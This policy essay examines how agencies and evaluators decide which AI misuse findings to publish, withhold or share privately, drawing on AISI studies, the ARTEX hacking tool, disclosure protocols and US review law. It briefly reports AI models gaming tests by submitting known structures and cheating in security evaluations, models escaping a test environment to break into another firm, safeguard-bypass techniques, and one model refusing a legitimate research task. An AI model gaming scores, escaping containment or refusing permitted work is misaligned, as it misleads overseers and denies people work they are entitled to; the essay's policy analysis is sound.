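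In the study behind the report's most striking biological result, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for viral recovery, the production of infectious virus from genetic material. Those who used advanced AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The whole interval is far above 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

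The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives 1.175, which corresponds to a success rate of 54%. If 2% had succeeded, the same ratio would give about 9%. Policymakers need the success rate as well as the ratio, because the right response depends on whether the tool usually works for novices.

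AISI withheld the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Attackers could learn from the published result that a chatbot is more useful than a search engine for this kind of planning, but not which virus was involved, which model did best or what it wrote. Health officials learned the size of the effect, which was larger than they might have assumed from RAND's earlier finding that chatbots mostly repeated what was on the internet.

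Pooled trends go out of date quickly. The report covers models released up to October 2025. By late November 2026, AISI had listed no second edition, though it had published many results for individual models after the first.

A publisher can report each model's results under a pseudonym, which reveals more than pooling the results but less than naming the models. In its first technical post, in May 2024, AISI named the models it had tested after colours, so readers could see how much the models differed but not which developer had made each one. AISI also used pseudonyms in the Trends Report for two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a way around one system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the other.

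Naming the weaker system would send attackers straight to it, which is a good reason to use a pseudonym. But the pseudonym also keeps customers from learning whose system is weaker. AISI found that differences in safeguards usually depended on how much effort and money a company had put into them, and companies that escape public blame have less reason to spend more. One compromise would be to withhold the name until the company has had time to fix its safeguards.

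Naming models does less harm when a test measures what they can do, because developers advertise their models' abilities anyway. In July 2026 AISI reported that two models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on computer security tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Network defenders can infer from this that after a closed model acquires a worrying skill, they have perhaps half a year before criminals can run something similar on their own machines, without a company watching. Criminals also learned from the report which models to download, but they could have found that in any public ranking.

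### Methods, test items and raw outputs

AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, initially kept the details of its methods confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed", as *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) explained. A company that knows what the tests contain can train its model to pass them, or to fail them convincingly. AISI planned to publish selected results, subject to restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or security-related information.

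AISI has since become more open about its methods than about its test items. In April 2024 it released Inspect, its testing software, for anyone to use. The Trends Report explains that AISI grades laboratory protocols on a ten-point scale, that a score below five means an essential component is missing, and that it checked selected protocols in a real laboratory. But the two sets of more than 280 chemistry and biology questions remain private. AISI also published experts' scores (42%, 48% and 64%) on three tasks in which models interpret laboratory images, but did not name the tasks.

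Publishing the grading scale but not the questions is sensible. Other scientists can use the scale to judge whether AISI marks too generously and to grade tasks of their own. The questions would show attackers which steps experts consider critical, which is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, even if every answer is in a textbook. Withholding the questions also keeps them usable, because models might otherwise learn the answers from the web during training.

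Some methods, however, are themselves attacks. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique for getting past the safeguards of the best-defended systems. Publishing a full description of such a technique is justified only if developers can respond faster than attackers can copy it.

Raw outputs are usually the riskiest part of a finding. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) shows how scientists handled them before chatbots became widespread. The Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, invited a small US company to speak at a conference about how its technology might be misused. To prepare, the company's researchers set their software to search for toxic molecules instead of medicines. It proposed about 40,000 candidates in less than six hours, including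 known chemical warfare agents.

Urbina and colleagues published the number of molecules generated, the time it took and a general account of the approach, but not the list of molecules. They made none of the substances and did not investigate how to make them. The list would have added nothing to the warning for most readers. Officials who control the sale of chemicals might have wanted it, but a publisher can send them such material privately. The researchers acknowledged that they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to generate them again.

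There is little official advice on these choices. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed them in AI 800-1, its voluntary guidance on managing the risk that people will misuse powerful AI models. It issued a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. NIST wants developers to be appropriately open about misuse risk, including how they assess and manage it, while taking care with details that could themselves assist misuse. It leaves developers to judge how much openness is appropriate. The guidance is for companies that build models, but a government body could apply the same principle. It would still have to decide which row of the table each finding belongs in.

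### Whether withholding works

Withholding a detail is pointless if attackers can easily reconstruct it from what is published. In October 2026, AISI and SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, tested whether coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs by themselves, could rebuild biological AI tools from published descriptions (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, *ReproBAIT*, 2026). Some developers describe such a tool in a paper but withhold the program, either to make money or to prevent misuse. That safeguard may fail if an agent can work backwards from limited public information, as AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) points out.

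The researchers chose three tools. ProteinMPNN designs protein sequences to fit a given shape. RFdiffusion3 generates protein structures and is much more complex, so they tested only one of its simpler functions. The third designs small molecules. Its developer has never released it, and the researchers withheld the tool's name and publication date because of commercial sensitivity.

The researchers gave each agent either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper, along with training data, one graphics processor and 12 hours, but no internet access. A separate computer scored each rebuilt tool on data the agent had not seen, as a percentage of the original tool's score on the same measure. Four agents made three attempts at each tool under each condition, 72 attempts in all. They also wanted to include Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task.

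| Tool | Average score, abstract only | Average score, full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed molecular design tool | 100.9% | 99.8% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN | 84.5% | 92.2% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3 | No clear success | No clear success | $31.24 |

The best agent, Claude Opus 5, averaged 109.5% on ProteinMPNN with the full paper and 101.0% with only the abstract. The original developers' training program reached 89% under the same 12-hour limit. A score above 100% means that Opus concentrated on the one measure that was scored, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues do not think it built a better tool.

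Withholding the full paper made surprisingly little difference. It lowered the average ProteinMPNN score by 7.7 percentage points and did not lower the score for the closed tool. For RFdiffusion3, results varied so much between attempts that the researchers could not detect an effect.

Secrecy may still be useful. ProteinMPNN has been public since 2022, so the agents may have remembered it from their training, and an automated check found signs of recall in 17 of the 24 attempts to rebuild it. An agent would probably do worse with a tool that had never been public. The result for the closed tool is more relevant to secrecy because the check flagged only 3 of 24 attempts. But those attempts were scored on an easy measure, the share of generated molecules that are chemically valid. Almost all of them scored close to the maximum, and chemically valid molecules aren't necessarily useful.

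RFdiffusion3 is limited evidence that complexity still gives some protection. The original training program scored zero within the 12 hours, so the agents' failure may reflect the time limit more than their ability.

The training data may matter more than the description. Every agent received the data, so the experiment could not show how well agents would do without them, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues recommend more work on controlling data. Such controls may not last, however. In a companion study, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), AISI found that removing hazardous data before training was an effective and selective safeguard for protein models, but that further training could undo it. The Frontier Model Forum had already warned in a July industry paper, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), that agents could weaken controls that rely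 mainly on restricting access to individual tools or datasets.

Although a threat assessment is not software, its publisher should assume that if the text describes a method and leaves out only the program, somebody with a capable agent and a few tens of dollars may be able to write the program. Withholding works better for facts that nobody can deduce, such as the name of a vulnerable site, the result of an unpublished laboratory experiment or the identity of an informant. It can also be worthwhile even if it only delays attackers. If criminals need six months to reconstruct a withheld detail, for example, hospitals have that long to prepare. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between defenders learning of a capability and attackers being able to use it.

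### When outsiders cannot check the evidence

Hiding evidence from attackers also hides it from people who might find mistakes in it. In the rebuilding test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% on RFdiffusion3, the most complex tool. Anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that it had succeeded. When the researchers examined the structures it had submitted, they found that 86 to 98% were nearly identical to known ones. The agent was looking up existing structures and submitting them instead of building a generator. This was not a rare event, as AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in every one of its computer security evaluations. Readers who receive only a score have to trust that the testers checked for cheating.

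Raw outputs can also change the explanation of a result. In a 2025 laboratory study by Active Site, chatbots did not give novices the expected uplift. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations with the chatbots. The chatbots had often given wrong advice, so the natural explanation, that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, was incomplete. This matters for policy because better models will give better advice, even if they cannot give people hands-on skill. The reanalysis found that 2026 models already gave better advice.

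AISI has made claims that outsiders cannot examine in this way. It wrote in the Trends Report that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a chatbot's help, and that those who used the chatbot more were more likely to succeed. The chatbot may have helped them, or the keenest participants may have asked more questions and would have done better anyway. Without knowing how the studies were designed, readers cannot tell which explanation is right or why the results look more alarming than Active Site's. AISI has said it hopes to publish more of this research. Transformer's headline about the findings, *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, included no such caveats.

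Pellat, Bommasani and colleagues, who criticize research on AI and biological risk, argue that assessing whether AI increases the risk requires a sound account of how it would do so and a robust method of testing that account. Some of them work for Mistral AI and Cohere, which develop models and would be burdened by new restrictions, but the standard is still reasonable. A score alone does not meet it, because readers who cannot see the test items cannot judge whether the tasks resemble what an attacker would have to do. If the publisher also withholds the methods, readers cannot judge the testing either.

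A publisher also chooses which findings to release. AISI's 2024 policy was to publish "a select portion" of its results, and it offered its feedback without a warranty of accuracy. If an agency runs 20 tests and publishes only the three most worrying results, each result could be correct and the overall picture still wrong. Security agencies have some interest in alarming the public, since alarm brings them funding, while a government that wants to attract AI companies has the opposite interest. Outsiders who see only the selected results cannot tell which interest influenced the selection, if either did.

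The agencies can fairly reply that nobody can take back published instructions, and that a test soon stops measuring anything once its questions are public. These reasons justify withholding some evidence, but not asking readers to trust it as much as evidence they can see. Publishers can do several things to give readers more reason to trust the withheld evidence.

The easiest detail to publish is the uncertainty in the scores. Claude Opus 5 averaged 22.8% on RFdiffusion3 with the full paper, but its three attempts scored 7.4%, 60.0% and 1.1%. Muthupandiyan and colleagues published every score, and this revealed nothing hazardous. AISI usually repeats each task ten times per model and adds error bars where it can. But error bars measure only how much results vary from one run to the next. They don't show whether a task was unrealistic or whether the testers failed to get a model's best performance.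 When AISI improved the supporting software around one leading model, the model's score on a set of computer security tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The earlier score had been too low, and error bars could not have shown that.

A publisher can also pair a secret task with a harmless substitute that demands similar skills, and release the substitute in full. If outsiders repeat the harmless test and get the same result, they have some reason to trust the secret one. The rebuilding test is one such substitute, since it used ordinary research tools to learn about dangerous ones. Choosing a good substitute is difficult. Opus's two best attempts to rebuild RFdiffusion3 scored nearly 60%, but almost none of the proteins they generated contained a beta sheet, a common structural element present in 98 of the original tool's 100. The score rewarded proteins that were easy to model and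 missed much of what makes the tool valuable. A harmless task may also fail to trigger safeguards that would block the dangerous one, in which case it overstates what an attacker could achieve.

Independent measurements of the same trend offer a similar check. AISI estimated that the length of the computer security tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. It used its own private tasks but took the method from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR had found a similar pattern in software development. The agreement makes a large error in AISI's trend less likely, though it does not verify the individual tasks.

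When no harmless substitute can be published, a second tester can examine the withheld material. AISI has tested several models jointly with its US counterpart, now called CAISI, including OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026. Two agencies are less likely than one to overlook a mistake, but allied governments may share assumptions about a Chinese model, and a joint test is not an independent replication. The reanalysis of the Active Site study is a better example, because a new team studied the original conversations with its own question and reached a conclusion that complicated the accepted one. A publisher that redacts outputs, as the GAO did in its tests of AI platforms, could let such a team see the unredacted version.

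Finally, a publisher can state what its evidence cannot support, which helps readers without helping attackers. AISI did this in its 2024 account of early work with the security firm Trail of Bits. The two had divided a computer attack into stages, compared a chatbot's performance with experts' at each stage, and concluded that chatbots might make novices more capable at a limited number of tasks. AISI added that the findings rested on experts' judgement and that nobody had measured how well people did without a chatbot, which means the study did not measure uplift.

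## Sending withheld detail to those who can use it

A publisher that keeps a detail out of a public report can still send it to the people who need it. An AI company would struggle to fix its chatbot's safeguards without seeing the conversations where they failed, and a bank's fraud team needs to know what the resulting scam calls sound like. Several restricted channels exist for sharing such material, but each leaves out some defenders and can leak.

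### Official markings

A *classified annex* holds the secret part of an otherwise public report. The US bill on terrorists' use of generative AI would allow one. Readers need a security clearance and a work-related reason to see it, and usually have to go to a secure room. An annex suits intelligence about a particular group, where a leak could expose an informant. But few hospitals, banks or local police forces employ anyone with a clearance, and many engineers who could repair an AI model don't have one either. Clearances also don't always prevent leaks. In 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, who had posted classified documents in an online chat group.

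For sensitive material that is not classified, US agencies use the label *controlled unclassified information* (CUI), which has gradually replaced older labels such as "For Official Use Only" since 2010. Readers need a lawful government purpose but no clearance, so an agency can send CUI to state officials, contractors and some companies. A firm with no connection to government may never hear that the document exists. Anyone who hears of it can request it under freedom of information law, and the label alone does not entitle the agency to refuse. CUI also passes through ordinary offices and email systems. In 2020 hackers stole about 269 gigabytes of files from a company that hosted websites for American police. Activists published the files, which included bulletins that federal agencies had meant only for police.

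The Pentagon marks its technical documents with a *distribution statement*, lettered A to F. Anyone may read a document marked A. B limits access to US government agencies, C to those agencies and their contractors, D to the Defense Department and its contractors, and E to the department itself. For F, the office that controls the document decides case by case. A contractor's report on tests of AI misuse fits this system well, but a hospital without a defence contract can normally read only documents marked A. Contractors' computers are also a frequent target of foreign spies. A restricted document does name the office that controls it, so an outsider who learns of the document knows whom to ask.

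### The Traffic Light Protocol

Computer security teams often need to warn people in other companies and countries, where official markings have little effect. Many use the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* from FIRST, an international association of such teams. The sender chooses from four labels, one of which has a stricter variant.

| Label | Who may receive the information | Who misses out |
|---|---|---|
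| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only, such as those present at a meeting | Even their own colleagues |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Members of the recipient's organisation who need to know | The organisation's clients |
| TLP:AMBER | Members of the organisation and its clients who need to know | Other organisations with the same problem |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | Everyone outside that community |
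| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Nobody |

If the sender does not define the community for a GREEN message, recipients should assume it means people who work in computer security. A publisher with a warning about voice fraud or biological misuse therefore has to define the community, or the message may never reach fraud investigators or health officials.

The labels depend on trust. Recipients must ask the sender before sharing anything more widely, but unless they have also signed a contract, the sender's main sanction is to stop sending them information. FIRST does not regard the labels as a classification scheme or intend them to affect freedom of information law, so an agency that receives an AMBER report may have to release it on request.

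All these channels reach only people the sender already knows about. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief 25-12* (2025) shows an easy way around this. CERT-EU, the computer security team for the EU's institutions, bases its monthly briefs entirely on open sources, marks them TLP:CLEAR and offers more information about any item on request. A defender it doesn't know can read the brief and ask for more, though someone then has to check who is asking.

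### One finding, from discovery to publication

When a single company can fix the problem, the quickest channel is a private message to that company. The GAO shared its test results with the companies this way. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from March 2026, when an evaluator from METR spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Anthropic repaired one gap less than 24 hours after METR found it.

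Private notice to a company does not reach its customers, the people criminals are targeting, or its competitors, whose models may have the same weakness. The company's staff can leak it. The repair can also reveal the weakness, because users who notice that a chatbot has begun to refuse certain requests may try them on other chatbots.

Coordinated disclosure is meant to reach more of the people who can use withheld detail, in a sensible order. Suppose a government contractor finds that a popular chatbot, which runs on its developer's own servers, coaches novices in a kind of telephone fraud against hospitals. The contractor first sends the developer the complete conversations so that its engineers can reproduce the failure. On the same day, a coordinator, perhaps a government office, receives a shorter report with the model's name and an estimate of how serious and repeatable the problem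 is. The coordinator asks other developers to check their own models. Hospitals and banks then learn what the calls sound like and which checks stop them, but not how to get the chatbot's help. The public hears last and may never receive the conversations.

Software practice offers some guidance on how long to delay publication. The CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988, traditionally gives companies 45 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and Google's Project Zero has long given them 90. Without a deadline, a company can postpone the repair indefinitely. An AI developer that can change its safeguards for every user at once should usually need less time than a software company whose customers must each install an update.

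People who find software flaws often publish the details if the deadline passes without a fix, so that users can at least disconnect the faulty product. But a hospital cannot disconnect a chatbot that criminals are using. A missed deadline is therefore a good reason to publish the warning but not the method. The contractor could also give hospitals more detail in private and press the developer to restrict the feature until it is fixed.

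Whether publication does good can depend on giving defenders a head start. In the earlier example with 2,000 organisations, 30% fixed the weakness, but only six months after publication, so first-year losses were slightly higher than without publication ($102 million against $100 million). If the publisher instead warns the organisations privately and publishes six months later, losses are $50 million in the first half of the year (2,000 × 0.05 × ½ × $1 million) and $42 million in the second (1,400 × 0.06 × ½ × $1 million), or $92 million in total.

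The private warning may leak before the six months are over, but each month it stays secret saves about $1.7 million. If it stays secret for more than about five weeks, first-year losses are lower than if the publisher had said nothing. These estimates assume that 30% of the organisations receive and act on a private warning, but a publisher rarely has a list of all 2,000.

### The 2024 proposal

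*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes a national system of this kind for the United States. The paper, which draws on interviews with 66 experts from government, industry, universities and elsewhere, recommends that Congress appoint a coordinator inside the government to receive reports, judge their urgency and pass the serious ones to defenders. Developers, evaluators working for them, independent researchers and government testers could all submit reports. Reports would cover dangerous abilities, even in models working exactly as their developers intended.

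The interviews pointed to four gaps. Tests of dangerous abilities were not reliable enough, and experts did not agree on which abilities were dangerous. People who found something had reasons not to tell the government. Existing federal reporting rules made it hard to use what companies did report. And for some new risks, such as deception by AI systems, no agency was clearly responsible.

In one of the proposal's scenarios, a company discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA, the US agency for civilian computer security. CISA verifies the result and informs the National Security Council, while the company tightens security around the model. Federal agencies then use the same model to find weaknesses and have them repaired. When an adversary builds a comparable model a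 year later, its attacks have minimal effect.

The scenario shows why early notice is valuable, but it assumes favourable conditions. Only the company that finds the ability has it, the company reports it promptly, and the defenders have a year. Downloadable models now catch up with closed ones so quickly that the agencies might have only six months.

The proposal was meant to strengthen the federal reporting rules that came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Congress does not appear to have appointed the coordinator. People who find a dangerous ability still have to work out for themselves which agencies and companies to tell.

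### When nobody can recall the model

Coordinated disclosure works for software because those who install a fix are usually the ones it protects, as when a hospital updates its computers. Safeguards in an AI model protect other people from the user, so a criminal who has downloaded the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) has no reason to switch to a safer version. The developer can publish a new version and delete the old one from its website, but cannot change or recall the copies that people already have.

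Telling the developer first therefore achieves little once the weights are public, except that it may make the next model safer. The best time to tell the developer is before release, when it can still delay. The 2024 proposal counts premature release of weights, along with theft, among the events that shorten the time defenders have. After release, the people to tell are those who can stop an attack at another point, such as banks, network operators and companies that make DNA to order. There are many more of them, so the detail is harder to keep secret. A deadline that depends on the developer's repair also makes no sense if no repair is coming, so the publisher could instead base it on how long these other defenders need to prepare.

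ARTEX, an open-source hacking tool released in July 2026, caused the same problem. It directs AI models to break into computer networks with little human help. Its developer said it was for authorised security tests, but withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse. By then other people had copies and modified versions, and a commercial edition existed. In early November researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. The tool works with models from many companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, so no single AI developer could have stopped it by changing its own models' safeguards.

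### The FBI's notice to network defenders

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), dated 13 November, is addressed to the organisations under attack. It contains *indicators of compromise* (technical traces that reveal an intrusion), recommended defences, and a table matching what attackers had done at each stage to a public catalogue of techniques. The FBI marked every page TLP:CLEAR, which means it can be shared without restriction.

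FIRST defines TLP:CLEAR as suited to information with little or no foreseeable risk of misuse, and a table of techniques that have worked arguably carries more risk than that. But a restricted notice would have missed many of the victims, who were spread around the world in at least ten industries. Some intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, which leaves no time to ask for access to a restricted list. The attackers also already knew most of the information. Greig (2026) reported in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that the security firm Censys had published research on the tool before the FBI did, and that Amazon released a study the same day as the FBI.

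It is harder to defend the passage in which the FBI named the family of AI models that attackers used most and gave the reasons, including weak safeguards. Lawmakers and the models' developer might want to know this, but a hospital's network staff can do little with it, and a novice attacker learns which model to choose. The FBI could have kept the passage for a restricted version, and the public version would have been almost as useful.

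Technical indicators also go out of date. On 5 December the FBI issued an update, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, counted 102 internet addresses in it. The FBI warned that cloud companies may reassign an address to a harmless customer, and advised recipients to investigate each address before blocking it. Attackers can also read the list and move to other addresses. A list marked AMBER would probably stay useful for longer, but fewer organisations would have it.

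Public release also exposed the November notice to misreading. It came out on a Friday when Americans were dealing with a series of unrelated failures, including a nationwide halt to flights. Stanton (2026) had to explain in *What is ARTEX?* that officials had not linked any of the failures to the tool.

A public document can still be written for particular readers. In October ten agencies from seven countries issued the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), also marked TLP:CLEAR. Its first pages list the sectors and job roles it is for, summarize it briefly for managers, and link to indicators in a format that security software can read.

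### From silence to a full report

When outsiders test a company's systems, a contract may determine how much the public learns. Charnock and colleagues examine *embedded assessments*, in which a developer gives independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have to systems, staff and documents. They focus mainly on how companies control their own AI agents, but anyone who tests for misuse with a company's cooperation has to negotiate similar terms. In all four options they describe, the developer receives the full findings privately.

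- **No information.** The public does not learn that the assessment took place. This protects secrets best, and puts no outside pressure on the company to fix anything.
- **A statement that it took place.** The evaluators name the developer, the purpose and the dates. Readers may wrongly conclude that the company passed.
- **A summary.** The evaluators add the main findings, their recommendations, what access they had and what remains uncertain, but not the evidence in detail.
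- **A detailed report.** The evaluators also publish their methods, evidence and reasoning, so that outsiders can tell strong conclusions from tentative ones. Preparing it takes longer and risks exposing a weakness.

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer would see each report first and could correct errors and remove sensitive information, but not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Some companies may insist on an exit clause, which lets them block the findings as long as the public is told the evaluation's purpose and dates. A company with such a clause could promise a full report, then allow only the purpose and dates to be published if the results were bad.

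Existing reports fall short of the recommendation. In the summer of 2026, the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. They published a detailed account, including the limits on their access and how much the redactions mattered. But their agreement let OpenAI remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the assessment's scope and terms. METR also acknowledged that its broader *Frontier Risk Report* left out some context without marking every omission. A government body that commissions such tests should settle these terms before testing begins, because a company that already knows the results are bad has little reason to agree to publication.

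Charnock and colleagues suggest that, in exceptional cases, evaluators could send a government body a largely unredacted report if the company fails to act. They doubt that companies will readily accept this while the assessments are voluntary.

### Tiers and liability

Participants in the risk-modelling workshop that Jackson and colleagues drew on favoured *tiered disclosure*, which gives different audiences different amounts of detail about the same finding. They supported sharing risk models' broad conclusions widely but keeping detailed scenarios and numerical estimates for trusted technical bodies. Some wanted each recipient's access to depend on its security clearance or legal responsibilities.

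Participants suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to share than its numbers, which can be more sensitive and may not apply elsewhere. A hospital probably gains more from learning that a fraud depends on one unchecked phone call than from an estimate of how often the fraud succeeds. But sharing the structure can also be hazardous if it shows attackers which steps matter most.

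The workshop also raised the question of what would protect a developer, an evaluator or a government body from lawsuits or a damaged reputation if it disclosed a risk before anyone had reduced it. Those with the most to disclose may find it safer to say nothing. Their fear is reasonable, because a company's own warning could become evidence against it. Charnock and colleagues note that courts may be able to compel disclosure of incident reports and board minutes once a company has shared them with evaluators.

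Participants proposed *safe harbours*, which are legal protections for those who report. For evaluators, this could be a developer's promise not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed limits. Protection for developers is harder to design. It should cover reporting a danger but not failing to deal with it afterwards, or a company could escape responsibility just by making a report.

### California's confidential reports

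California law requires one form of tiered disclosure. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The act, as published on the legal website Counsel Stack, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

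On the reporting form, companies give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved their internal use of a model. They are not asked for the method. Members of the public can also report incidents, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal for both groups.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office or the state's attorney general may send them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's computer security and national security. Once a federal agency has a copy, federal law governs its release. The main difference from the 2024 proposal is that the office does not have to alert defenders. The list of recipients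 does not include hospitals, banks or rival AI companies.

From 1 January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise public safety, US national security, or a developer's trade secrets or computer security, and anything that state or federal law prohibits it from including. The office must send the report to the Legislature and the Governor, but the law does not expressly require publication. Publication seems likely, since an entry in an official online list, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, has a space for a link to each year's report.

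The reports will contain little about misuse that testers have foreseen but nobody has yet attempted. Most of the events that count as critical safety incidents involve actual harm, and an analysis for the California Legislature describes them as incidents "that have materialized". A test result showing that a company's model could help a poisoner does not count as an incident by itself.

Large developers must also send the office summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but only for risks from their own internal use of models. According to the California State Assembly, catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers first intended the assessments to be public but later made the summaries confidential. The law limits access to staff with a specific need to know. The yearly report only has to cover incidents.

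Anonymity may also be hard to preserve because so few companies build models of this kind. If the office reviews only two or three incidents a year, readers may be able to identify the companies from news coverage. The office could prevent that by describing the incidents more vaguely, but defenders would then learn less.

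## Reviewing the text before release

After an author decides what to publish, someone else may still be able to delay, cut or block the text. A *security review* checks for classified or otherwise protected information. A *hazard review* checks for material that would help an attacker, whether or not it is secret. A *policy review* checks for conflict with the government's official position. Officials often combine the three, although the reviews differ in who decides and what reviewers can demand.

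| Review | Who usually does it | What reviewers can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Security | The agency's security office | Deletions, backed by law or a signed agreement |
| Hazard | Often nobody; sometimes a journal or an advisory board | Usually nothing, because they can only advise |
| Policy | The department's policy staff | Changes to official texts, but seldom to private ones |

Suppose a draft report on voice fraud names a police informant, explains a method pieced together from newspapers, and criticises a ministry for neglecting the problem. The security review should catch the informant's name. Only a hazard review would catch the method, because it contains no secrets. The criticism should concern only the policy reviewers. If a single office does all three reviews and blacks out the criticism without giving a reason, readers cannot tell whether the office did so to protect the public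 or the minister.

### The US defence review

The Department of Defense instruction *Security and Policy Review of DoD Information for Public Release* (2014, last amended in 2022) sets out the US military's review procedure. It covers official information prepared "by or for" the department's staff if the subject could attract national interest or cause controversy between agencies. Most reports on AI misuse would qualify. Security reviewers look for classified and controlled information, and for harmless-looking details that together could expose a secret. Policy reviewers look for conflicts with department or government policies or programmes. The submitting office must first check that the text "reflects the organization's policy position".

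The reviewers can clear a text, with or without optional suggestions, clear it on condition that the author makes certain changes, or refuse to clear it. They can also require extra wording, such as a disclaimer. The author has 60 days to appeal, and a senior official in the same department makes the final decision.

The instruction does not provide for a separate hazard review. Reviewers consider what a text would reveal in combination with public data, but they are looking for exposed secrets and military operations, so a guide to defrauding hospitals compiled entirely from newspapers could pass.

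The department's inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct, is exempt from the policy review but may still submit texts for security review. This is a sensible model for any body whose job is to criticise the government, because it protects secrets without letting officials edit the criticism.

Current and former staff who write privately face a narrower test under the Department of Defense's *Prepublication and Security Review of Privately Written Works* (2024), a memorandum due to expire after one year. Reviewers can require an author to remove classified information, information that a law, regulation or signed agreement protects, and anything else that poses "an identifiable and describable risk to national security". They cannot demand changes on policy grounds. The national security ground comes closest to a hazard review, since it could cover an unclassified method of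 attack.

Authors must submit articles at least 15 business days before publication and books at least 120. If the department does not reply, they still do not have permission to publish. A review can run past 240 business days, or about eleven months, if a general or senior civilian justifies the delay in writing. An assessment of particular AI models would be out of date by then.

An author who wants a deleted passage restored has 30 days to ask and must show that the government has officially released or acknowledged the information. A list of newspaper articles is not enough, because an insider who repeats press reports could confirm a rumour.

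### The CIA and the Snepp case

The CIA has its own review board, long called the Publications Review Board and now the Prepublication Classification Review Board. People who have worked for the agency, including contractors, must send the board anything they plan to publish about intelligence, for the rest of their lives. The board can remove only classified information from a former employee's text. For current employees, the agency can also object that publication would interfere with its work or damage foreign relations, which amounts to a limited policy review.

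Breaking the duty to submit carries real penalties because of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). When Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968, he promised not to publish anything about it without prior approval. He later published *Decent Interval*, a book about the agency's activities in South Vietnam, without submitting it. For the purposes of the case, the government conceded that the book contained no classified information. By six votes to three, the Court still made him hand over his profits, which at the time of the suit included about $60,000 in advances. He also had to submit his future writing for review.

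The majority reasoned that a former agent cannot judge alone which details might expose a source, because the agency knows more than he does. The CIA's director had testified that after Snepp's book and others like it, informants had stopped working with the agency and foreign intelligence services had complained. The majority denied that reviewing a text before publication was censorship. If the agency and an author could not agree on a passage, the agency would have to ask a court to forbid publication.

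Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the dissenters, answered that the CIA would have had to clear this book unchanged, so Snepp's profits did not come from breaking his promise. He also warned that reviewers might misuse their power to delay a critical work, or press its author for changes that secrecy did not require. His warning matters especially for threat assessments, because a long enough delay can make one useless even if the text is unchanged. But the courts have kept to the majority's view. In 2021 a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to the review system by five former officials, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following year.

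The Snepp ruling depended on a signed promise and a position of trust. The same reasoning applies to a contractor's employee who makes that promise in return for access to secrets, but not obviously to a consultant who works only from open sources. An older Department of Defense directive left contractors' disclosures to separate industrial-security rules. A standard clause in defence contracts forbids the contractor to release even unclassified information about the work without written approval, unless the information is already public or officials have agreed that the work is fundamental research. Contractors also cannot sign the form that starts the defence review, so a firm that wants to publish an unwelcome report needs an official to submit it.

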